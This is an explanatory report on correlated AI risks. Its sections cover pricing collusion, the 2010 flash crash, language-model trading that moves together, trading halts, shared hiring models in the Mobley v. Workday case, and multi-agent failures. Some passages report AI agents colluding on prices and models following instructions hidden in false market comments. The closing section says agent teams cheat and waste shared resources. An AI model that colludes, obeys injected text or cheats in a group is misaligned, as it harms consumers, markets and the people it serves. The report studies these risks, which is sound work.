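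Online marketplaces can act without proving intent. Keppo and colleagues mention a proposal to show cheaper sellers more prominently, so that a price cut attracts more customers. If this raised the reward for undercutting in the example from $250 to $300, the patience that sellers need to keep prices high would rise from 1/2 to 3/4, and some pairs of sellers could no longer collude. However, researchers designed such measures for Q-learning programs, and language models may react differently. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also have little incentive to bring prices down.

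Mixing different kinds of program worked well in the laboratory, but it is hard to order firms to differ. Keppo and colleagues propose a more practical version: officials who review a merger would ask whether it would give competing firms the same pricing objectives. Those officials already look at the number of sellers. Based on the experiment's figures, a merger that reduced a market from five patient agents to four would raise the margin above the competitive price from 3% to 11%, and a further merger, leaving three, would raise it to 36%. Competition authorities can block such mergers under existing law without showing that any program colluded, but they can do little for a town that has only ever had two petrol stations.

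## Trading algorithms and sudden market crashes

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then recovered within about half an hour, although no news was big enough to explain either move. This "flash crash" is the best documented case of automated programs driving a market down together. Unlike high prices set by independent pricing agents, it also has a remedy, which seems to have worked on the day. The exchange where the crash began stopped trading for five seconds, and prices there started to rise again.

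### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

The standard account, on the CFTC's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), comes from staff of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) later studied every trade in the E-mini, the contract where the trouble started. The E-mini is a bet on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 at the time.

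At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when prices were already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. The program did not consider the price or how long the sale should last. The regulators did not name the seller. Press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

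At first, other traders bought what the program sold. Some were high-frequency traders, who buy and sell rapidly all day and try to hold very little at any moment. Others bought E-minis and sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the selling to the stock market.

The high-frequency traders soon began selling what they had bought, much of it to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in those fourteen seconds, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, which counted a contract again each time it was resold. If traders passed the same contracts back and forth until volume rose from 10,000 to 40,000 a minute, the program would try to sell 3,600 contracts in the next minute instead of 900, even though no new buyers had appeared.

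By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and most buyers had withdrawn. At 2:45:28 the outstanding offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number available that morning. Duffy (2010), who chaired the exchange's parent company, told a Senate committee that after several traders sold a total of just 1,100 contracts, the price had dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second.

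That drop triggered the exchange's safeguard, which stops all trading in the contract when a chain of orders is about to push the price too far. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade, and an auction then set a new opening price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The pause did not cover individual shares, and many of them kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors' orders to sell automatically if the price dropped. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

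### What one firm could have prevented

The mutual fund company could very probably have prevented this particular crash. Within the previous year it had sold a similar quantity through a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes. Including a minimum price in the program's instructions might have been enough to prevent the crash.

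No single high-frequency trader could have done much to stop the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues counted 16 such accounts and found that together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while 75,000 were for sale. If one of the 16 had kept buying, it might have absorbed a few hundred more. The group did worsen the crash shortly before the pause by quickly selling about 2,000 contracts. But the relationship between their trading and price changes was the same as on the three previous days, so there was no malfunction to fix.

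The lack of buyers is a similar case. Nobody trading E-minis had a duty to keep offering to buy, and a firm that stayed while the others left would have had to buy what everybody else was selling. It made sense for each firm to withdraw, but because so many did, sellers had almost no one to sell to.

Some misuse also occurred. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with trying to push the price down that day by placing large sell orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

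The 2010 crash is less clearly structural by the counterfactual test than people often assume, since it probably would not have happened if one firm had given its selling program different instructions. But stopping that sale would not have made the market safe. Some other large seller could have arrived on another day when buyers were scarce, and the fast traders would have behaved the same way.

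### How selling feeds on itself

An invented example shows how a crash can happen without a large, careless trader. A share costs $100, and ten funds all use the same program to limit their losses. For every dollar the price fell in the previous minute, each program sells enough shares to push the price down another 8 cents.

Suppose an outsider sells some shares and the price drops by $1. The ten programs respond by selling, which lowers the price by another 80 cents. That drop leads them to sell again, which lowers it by 64 cents, then by about 51 cents, and so on. The drops add up to $5, five times the original.

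With *n* funds, each fall is 0.08*n* times the previous one, and the falls add up to 1/(1 − 0.08*n*) dollars if 0.08*n* is less than 1.

| Funds using the program | Total fall after a $1 drop |
|---|---|
| 5 | $1.67 |
| 9 | $3.57 |
| 10 | $5.00 |
| 11 | $8.33 |
| 12 | $25.00 |
| 13 | no limit until other buyers step in |

If one of the ten funds gives up the program, the price still falls by $3.57, compared with $5 when all ten use it, so most of the harm remains. A single fund matters even less in a market with more funds. If 50 funds each push the price down by 1.6 cents for every dollar it falls, the total drop is again $5, and removing one fund only reduces it to $4.63.

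A fund also has a reason to keep the program. If it is going to sell, it does better to sell near $99 than near $95, and it can't stop the fall by waiting while the others sell. A fund that can wait out the crash faces less risk, because prices may recover in half an hour, as they did in 2010. But many funds can't wait, because they have borrowed money or promised clients a limit on losses.

The table also shows why this risk is hard to foresee. The sixth fund to adopt the program adds 25 cents to the fall and the twelfth adds almost $17, although both bought the same software for the same reason. The twelfth fund could not discover this difference from its own records.

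### Whether language models would sell together

The 2010 programs followed fixed rules that their owners had written. Language models can base trades on an interpretation of the news, so two of them might react differently to the same fall in prices. But similar reactions are also possible, because a few companies train most of the models on similar data.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the main economies, reported on how financial firms depend on a few critical AI suppliers. It was concerned partly about how hard it would be to replace one. An earlier FSB report had listed correlated markets among the ways AI could threaten financial stability.

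Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how alike the models are. They gave seven language models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each decision that was a plain response to the gap between a share's price and its true value. They then checked whether the remainders moved together. If the remainders were independent, one model's odd purchase would tend to cancel another's odd sale. If they have an average correlation ρ and each has variance σ², the variance of the average across *N* models is

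(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first part of the variance shrinks as more models join, but the second stays the same and sets a floor. In the experiment, the variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of models would only cut the variance by about half. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so using several suppliers may not solve the problem. The experiment had only seven models, which form 21 overlapping pairs, so the trend with capability needs a larger test.

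Similar behaviour is not always dangerous. Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market in which the true value of a share jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. When the agents had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced more of the random traders. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average error grew to between five and seven times the baseline. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

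The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the result partly reflects how readily models follow instructions hidden in what they read, a security problem that developers can work on. Another limitation is that real rumours usually meet some disagreement. Still, the experiment identifies the condition that matters, a mistake that all the agents share.

### Less herding, for an awkward reason

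Officials have also worried about herding, where traders ignore their own information and copy the market. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk" (Treasury & Risk, *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets*, 2025). Later that year two Federal Reserve staff economists found the opposite in an experiment.

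Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated other economists' study of finance professionals. An asset is normally worth 50, but there is a 15% chance that an event has changed its value to 0 or 100. If so, most traders get a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They trade one after another and can see what earlier traders did. A trader who buys on a good signal and sells on a bad one is using private information, while one who does the same thing on either signal may be herding.

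| Type of decision | Finance professionals | AI agents | AI agents told how to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the private signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Buys or sells whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 59% |

The remaining decisions in each column mostly involved not trading on at least one of the signals. The agents avoided herding, which makes AI look like a calming influence in the first two columns, but their written reasoning shows that they did so largely by overlooking the information in earlier trades. In one round, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 on a good signal and 30 on a bad one, so it chose to buy on the good signal and sell on the bad one. It had ignored the earlier trades, which mostly came from people with signals of their own. With those trades included, the asset was worth 96 on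 a good signal and 83 on a bad one, so buying was right either way.

When Hansen and Lee prompted the agents to make the most profitable decision, the agents used the earlier trades, and 47% of their decisions were herding. A trading firm would want its agent to do the same, so the low figure may describe agents that nobody with money at stake would use for long. The models in the experiment are also already well out of date. This kind of herding can also move the price towards the true value, because the earlier trades contain real information. Hansen and Lee also found that the agents were less rational than they looked, since a quarter of their decisions were plainly wrong when a red signal meant good news and a green one bad news.

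The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Hansen and Lee studied agents that might copy each other, whereas Ross and colleagues studied agents that reach similar conclusions separately. Agents that never look at one another can still all sell at once if they read the same false report.

Results from other laboratory markets are mixed. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models kept prices near the true value in a game where human players usually produce bubbles, but also that results varied less between AI traders than between human ones. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that agents expected recent price movements to continue, as human investors often do, and that this affected the market's stability. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reported widely varied outcomes and argued that this made it hard to predict whether a bubble would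 form. Because results depend so much on the model and its instructions, nobody can yet say whether AI traders will make markets more or less stable overall. The most worrying finding is the smaller variation among AI traders, since the damage in the ten-fund example depends on how many traders respond in the same way.

### What the authorities did in 2026

In June, Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that AI trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison, and that this might call for new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank was also exploring "kill switches" for trading (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that such agents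 might collude or make it harder to find a buyer in a crisis (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment that month looked at agents in different institutions responding to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

The Bank has been slower to act on agents selling together. In October it was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In November it confirmed a test for 2027 of how firms would cope with sophisticated cyberattacks and disrupted services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). A firm could do well in that test even if it ran the same trading agent as all its competitors. To find out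 whether agents would sell together, a supervisor would have to run many firms' agents through the same scenario and let each one's trades move the price the others see.

By mid-November the FSB had finalised 12 sound practices to advise the boards and managers of individual financial institutions on adopting AI. These may prevent a badly designed program like the one in 2010, but a fund's managers can't learn from their own systems how many other funds would sell at the same moment. Only an authority that collects information from all the funds could learn this, and the FSB described such monitoring in its 2025 report as "still at an early stage" (quoted in Investment Executive's *As AI takes off, regulators struggle to keep up*).

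### Trading halts in March 2020

The main existing remedy is a trading halt or a price limit, neither of which requires anyone to know why traders are selling. A trading halt stops all trading for a set time once the price has moved by a set amount. A price limit lets trading continue but forbids any trade outside a given price range. Either one interrupts the sequence in the ten-fund example and gives slower buyers, including people, time to notice that a $100 share is selling for $97.

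The United States already had a rule for halting all share trading in 2010, but it required a fall of at least 10%, and the main index fell by about 9%. Regulators then tightened the rules. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops share trading nationwide for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Each share also has price limits based on its average price over the past five minutes, and trading in the share pauses if its price stays at a limit for 15 seconds.

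The new market-wide halt was first triggered in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes and resumed in an orderly way. The decline never reached the 13% mark. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

The halts did not end the decline. On 16 March 2020, the index closed 12% down, its worst day since 1987, and it did not reach its lowest point until the following week. Investors were reacting to very bad news about the economy, which a pause could not change, so the continued fall was not really a failure of the halts. Halts are meant for falls like that of May 2010, when prices no longer reflected what anyone thought shares were worth. It is difficult to measure how much they helped in 2020, because there was no comparable market without halts.

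The limits on individual shares worked less well on 24 August 2015, when they triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses. Many of these were in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep such a fund's price in line with its holdings by comparing it with the prices of those shares, and they could not do so while trading in some of the shares was paused.

### How China's halts hastened the selling

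China introduced a market-wide halt at the start of 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. A 5% move in its main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the rest of the day. On 4 January, the first day of the new rule, prices hit both thresholds. On 7 January, they fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and when trading resumed after the pause, the fall reached 7% within a minute or two. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying it had a "magnet effect".

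The magnet effect starts when prices have fallen by 5% and an investor who needs cash today knows that a further 2% fall will close the market until tomorrow. Waiting for a recovery is now risky, so the investor sells immediately, and so does everyone else in the same position. Their sales bring on the closure they feared. In terms of the ten-fund example, the rule gave investors a new reason to sell when prices fall.

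The evidence for this is suggestive, but it comes from only two days, when investors were also worried about China's currency and the coming end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Under the American rule, investors have much less reason to rush to sell, because prices have to fall another six percentage points after the first halt before trading stops again. At most times of day, that second halt also lasts only 15 minutes.

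AI trading agents could strengthen the magnet effect. The thresholds are public, so any competent agent can work out when a halt is close and try to sell before it, all within milliseconds. Nobody seems to have tested this with language models, although it would be fairly easy to add to the simulated markets described above.

### What a halt needs in order to work

A halt works only if all the trading happens in one place or every place can be stopped together. In 2010, one safeguard could stop all trading in E-minis because they trade on a single exchange, but shares traded on many exchanges and kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. On 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar within minutes. The American exchange where E-minis trade paused its contracts on the pound, but banks and funds around the world kept trading the currency directly with each other. The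 Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, later found that the pause may have made matters worse, because dealers who relied on the exchange's prices stopped offering to buy.

A circuit breaker also needs a trigger that everyone can measure, which in a market is the price. Setting the trigger takes judgement, as China discovered, but no one has to prove that a program malfunctioned or that its owner meant any harm. This is a great advantage over competition law, where prosecutors have to prove that firms had an agreement.

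Finally, somebody must have the power to stop everyone at once. A fund that stopped selling on its own would be left holding the shares. A kill switch for AI agents might not stop everyone, depending on its design. Turning off one firm's agents would help in a case like the mutual fund company's sale in 2010. But if supervisors switched off every AI agent in a falling market, they would also remove the agents that were buying, and in 2010 a lack of buyers turned a large sale into a crash.

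Even if a trading halt works perfectly, all ten funds still have the same program when trading resumes. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) describes a model in which ordinary savers follow automated advice based on a few shared language models. Spreading the savers across more AI companies did not reduce mass selling in this model, which fits the finding that language models from different companies behave much alike. Making the savers' automatic rules less synchronised did reduce it. Regulators could require this, for instance by having advice services vary the thresholds at which they sell. Customers might object, since some would sell later than others and at a lower price.

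## Employers who screen applicants with the same model

Employers who screen job applicants with similar models may all reject the same person. This is a correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong on the same cases because they share a model, data or method. The rejections happen one at a time over months, without the sudden fall in prices that would reveal a problem if savers with similar AI advisers all sold on the same day. Researchers call the shared reliance behind these failures *algorithmic monoculture*, after regions where every farmer plants the same crop and one disease can destroy it all. In hiring, it can leave employers with weaker staff and shut some applicants out of work.

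### How a better ranking can lead to worse hiring

Employers can all end up worse off by screening applicants with the same program, even if it judges applicants better than their own recruiters do. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using a model in which two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or buy a ranking from a vendor. The two firms' recruiters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but both firms get the same one. The firms hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available, and nobody turns down an offer.

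In an invented example of the problem, there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. A firm's recruiters identify the outstanding candidate half the time and otherwise rank her last. The vendor's software identifies her 70% of the time.

| | A's chance of hiring her | B's chance of hiring her | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
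| Only A uses the software | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the software | 35% | 35% | 70% |

In the middle row, A hires first half the time, and then it has a 70% chance of getting her. When A hires second, it can get her only if B has missed her, so its chance is 35%. The average is 52.5%.

If B relies on its own recruiters, buying the software raises A's chance of hiring her by 15 percentage points. If B already has the software, buying it raises A's chance from 32.5% to 35%. The same is true for B, so both firms buy, and each ends up with a 35% chance instead of the 37.5% it would have if both kept their own recruiters. She also goes unhired 30% of the time instead of 25%, because a single mistake by the shared software rules her out at both firms, while two separate teams of recruiters would both have to miss her.

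The trap arises only within a certain range of software accuracy. If the software recognised her more than 75% of the time, both firms would gain even by sharing it. If it did so less than two-thirds of the time, a firm whose rival had the software would do better to keep its own recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for recruiters of any accuracy, some more accurate program creates the trap, provided two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on a list must still be better on average than the second name on it. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first is a worse judge. Both conditions always hold in one standard model of ranking errors, but in another, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

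The losses in their examples are also small. In one, the people hired are worth about 4% less than if both firms had used recruiters. In another, with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Firms can also adapt. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that results improve greatly when firms use the shared ranking strategically instead of just following it.

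A slower problem, which may matter more, is that an employer rarely finds out whether rejecting someone was a mistake, and if every employer follows the same ranking, nobody finds out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulated people choosing in turn between two options based on each option's past results. If the better option had an unlucky start, people dropped it and never learned that it was better. This happened more often when everyone saw the same results than when separate groups saw only their own.

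### When every employer rejects the same person

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a suitable applicant with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, all ten reject her with probability 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about once in ten million cases. If they all use the same model and make the same error, all ten reject her in one case in five.

Each employer wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants whether the employers' errors are independent or shared, so none of them could detect the difference in its own records. If 100 suitable people apply to all ten employers, they receive about 200 wrongful rejections in total in both cases. Independent errors spread these over most of the 100 people, while shared errors give 20 people ten rejections each and the other 80 none.

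Something like this seems to have happened to Kyle Behm, an American job seeker whose story Hedden and Raghavan take from the writer Cathy O'Neil. One firm after another rejected him, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 proof, but he and Hedden now think critics exaggerate the danger to applicants. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not employers share a model. The one-in-five figure rests on the assumption that everyone who passes the screening gets a job, which requires more jobs when errors are independent. Firms that share a ranking can also hire different people, because once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the next will want the second. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that the same people would miss out every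 year, since any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance at work.

They are right that shared errors change who is out of work but not how many people are. Their argument about change over time is weaker, because a model may misjudge people for something they can't alter, such as an illness or the year they graduated. People who can't get hired also can't build a record of recent performance at work.

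### How alike the errors of real models are

Research on this problem predates the use of chatbots in hiring. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found that machine learning systems built from shared components can fail the same people. Toups and colleagues (2023) found similarly uniform outcomes among systems already in use.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistake. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. In a second comparison, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company made more similar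 errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer picked one of the 20 models at random, around 20% got none. If all the employers had used one model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and left out the other 75%. Using different models therefore excluded far fewer applicants than sharing one model would have, but far more than independent decisions would have. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not every exclusion was a mistake.

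In a second simulation, each employer had one job to fill. Employers did worst when they all used the same model, but the applicants they hired were more likely to get a job they wanted, because the favourites could choose among several offers. Sharing a model also made sending many applications less useful. An applicant who sent 30 applications instead of one was about seven times as likely to find a job if employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model. This is bad for someone the model misjudges, though it also reduces the advantage of people with time to apply everywhere.

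The newest evidence suggests that part of the similarity between models comes from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten freely available models from ten companies, each before and after this stage. Each model read a job advertisement and two short career profiles and chose whom to interview. The researchers varied one profile's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and repeated every choice 20 times. They counted a profile as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose it less than half the time.

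The models excluded 5.6% of profiles before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. If the ten models had chosen at random, they would have reached that level of agreement on only about 1%. Most of the increase seems to have an innocent cause, since post-training made the models better at matching skills and experience to the job, and one of the two profiles had to lose. The age gap is harder to excuse, because the older and younger versions of a profile differed only in name and graduation date. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of the older versions and 14.5% of the younger ones, and eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants. The profiles were simpler than real résumés and the models were fairly small, so the gap may be different in commercial products.

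### Who could prevent the harm

Hacker and colleagues distinguish the failure of one widely used model from the failure of several models that go wrong together. If every employer uses one vendor's program, the vendor could prevent much of the harm by correcting it, just as RealPage could have changed its rent software, so that case fails the counterfactual test. If the employers use ten programs from ten companies and the programs make the same mistakes, correcting one leaves the other nine unchanged, which makes this case the clearer structural risk.

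An employer can reduce the problem on its own by no longer using the shared model, but it has little reason to. In the example with two firms, if A went back to its own recruiters, the chance that someone hires the outstanding candidate would rise from 70% to 85%. But A's own chance of hiring the candidate would fall by 2.5 points, while B's would rise by 17.5. In a larger market, one employer could hire only as many of the misjudged applicants as it had vacancies, so most of them would remain shut out.

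### What *Mobley v. Workday* can show

Derek Mobley, an American job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Employers are usually liable for discrimination in their own hiring, but the judge accepted that Workday might be liable as their agent, because they had plausibly handed it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) summarises the ruling.

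In May 2025 the judge let applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group. The law firm DWT (2025) notes that the bar is low at this stage and that courts look more closely once both sides have gathered evidence. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so the group could include hundreds of millions of people, according to the legal blog Law and the Workplace (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

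On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse class status for the other claims. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes filings in which Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, there may be no single shared model. Workday adds that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This proves little, because most job applications end that way anyway, and a useful comparison would need the rates for each group of employers.

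One allegation in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* describes something close to the opposite of monoculture. According to the court order on Midpage's page for the case, Mobley alleges that one tool detects when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends them less often to that employer. Such a tool would copy each employer's prejudices rather than impose one prejudice on all of them.

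The case may resolve whether a vendor is liable for discrimination by its software, and perhaps whether these tools put older, Black or disabled applicants at a disadvantage. It can't resolve how much harm comes from employers using the same tool. The test in discrimination law is whether a group fares worse, so a biased tool can break the law at a single employer. A tool that wrongly rejected the same fifth of applicants everywhere might break no discrimination law if it rejected every group at the same rate. The best evidence on repeated rejection would be records that follow the same applicants across employers, with and without the software. Such records could become public through the lawsuit, but neither side needs them to win.

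### Different vendors, or a lottery

A halt like those in share trading would not help here. No sudden fall would trigger it, and once it ended, employers would go back to the same models and reject the same people.

Using several vendors would help applicants less than it could, because real models' errors are not independent. If they were, and the ten employers in the earlier example split between two vendors, both models would have to be wrong about the applicant for her to lose everywhere, and the chance of that would fall from 20% to 4%. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, employers got the best hires when each used the newest model from a different company, even though the newest models made more similar errors. An employer that chose a less accurate model for variety would therefore tend to hire weaker people, while applicants and its competitors benefited.

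Some critics want to forbid any one company's algorithm from dominating a sector's hiring. That would help against a single flawed program, but not against programs from ten companies that all make the same decisions. Bone and colleagues suggest that developers create their own post-training data instead of relying on common public sets. This could make the models differ more, but it costs money, and customers pay for accuracy, not for a model that differs from its competitors.

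Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared model need not be worse if it combines many independent assessments. In their simulations, firms found slightly better candidates with a shared ranking that averaged all their estimates than they did separately. But someone would still have to produce those estimates, and each firm would rather use the others' than pay for its own.

Employers could also decide close cases by lottery, an idea related to the philosopher Kathleen Creel's proposal that firms randomise their screening. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants and 20 interviews to offer. It invites the top ten and draws the other ten by lot from the 20 people ranked next. If ten employers all rank the same woman 25th, she gets no interviews without a lottery. With a separate lottery at each employer, she has an even chance at each and would miss out everywhere only about once in a thousand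 cases. The draws would have to be separate, because if the vendor drew once and sent the result to all ten employers, she would still miss out everywhere half the time.

Hedden and Raghavan object to randomisation because fairness may require giving jobs to those with the strongest claims. This objection has less force for close decisions, where a model can't reliably distinguish the 15th applicant from the 25th. A bigger limitation is that the lottery doesn't help a good applicant whom every model ranks 90th. Another approach gives extra credit to applicants whose estimates are uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite a test on a large American company's hiring data, where this approach selected a more diverse group than methods that chose the applicants with the highest estimates.

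Either method requires the employer to interview some people who look slightly weaker and to explain to others why they lost a draw. An employer that did this alone would bear the whole burden and give the applicant one extra chance in ten. It might discover good people the model had overlooked, but its competitors could try to hire them once they had done well in the job.

### Human review and discrimination law

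A right to human review would let rejected applicants ask a person to reconsider the decision. EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. Independent reviewers could make employers' errors independent of one another, though a reviewer who sees the model's score first may follow it. People also share prejudices, and Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. But human prejudice can vary between firms. In an earlier experiment that Bone and colleagues describe, employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants, and the gap differed greatly between employers, so an applicant had some chance of fairer treatment elsewhere.

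Employers buy screening software largely to avoid having people read applications. If applicants had requested a review of one in every hundred of the 1.1 billion rejections in the Workday case, at five minutes each, reviewers would have needed more than 900,000 hours. An employer that offered reviews when its competitors didn't would have to pay for reviewers' time while they avoided that expense. Applicants would also need to know that a model had rejected them, and many don't.

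One advantage of discrimination law is that employers can't opt out of it. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has, since October 2026, barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, and that New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation of its law on automated hiring tools. Complying means paying for audits and sometimes giving up a tool that otherwise works well. Few employers would look for bias voluntarily, because the results could help someone sue them, and a firm that dropped a biased but useful tool might lose good applicants to one that kept it.

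Sharing a model can even make this kind of law more effective. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination is easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm rather than many. A successful claim against one vendor could change decisions at thousands of employers. But the law doesn't protect people whom a model misjudges for reasons, such as an unusual career, that are unrelated to a protected characteristic.

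New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues found little research on how errors correlate across models or employers. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits that measure this. Economists already send fictitious applications to many employers to test for prejudice, and a regulator could do the same with screening software, counting how often the same applicant is rejected everywhere. An employer couldn't run this test because it doesn't see whom its competitors reject.

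## Teams of AI agents that behave worse than one agent

AI agents increasingly interact, both when companies split a job among several agents that read each other's work and when different people's agents use the same calendars, budgets and marketplaces. Although developers still test most agents one at a time, experiments published in 2026 found that agents that behave well alone can cheat, overlook dangers and waste shared resources in a group. A company can do a good deal to prevent this among its own agents by putting one of them in charge of safety and writing down what safety requires, but nobody has the authority to do that for agents from different companies.

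### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides group failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate although they share a goal. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as the pricing agents did.

A test of one agent can miss failures that arise in groups. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents in which each agent could request resource A or B. A group finished all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. Choosing A can be sensible for any one agent, but the group fails if all nine choose it. When each agent in a group received a different random number, nine of 24 groups finished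 every job, although the total number of requests for A barely changed. The numbers helped only by making agents in the same group less alike, much as separate lotteries would in hiring.

AI agents can come into conflict even when none of them makes a mistake. If two researchers' agents share a computing budget that covers half of their combined needs, each can serve its own user faithfully and the money may still run out before the most important job is done. Making either agent more faithful to its user would not help.

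Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make group failures more likely. One is network effects, where a small change in a few agents, or in who is connected to whom, changes how the whole group behaves.

### Payments that are permitted one at a time

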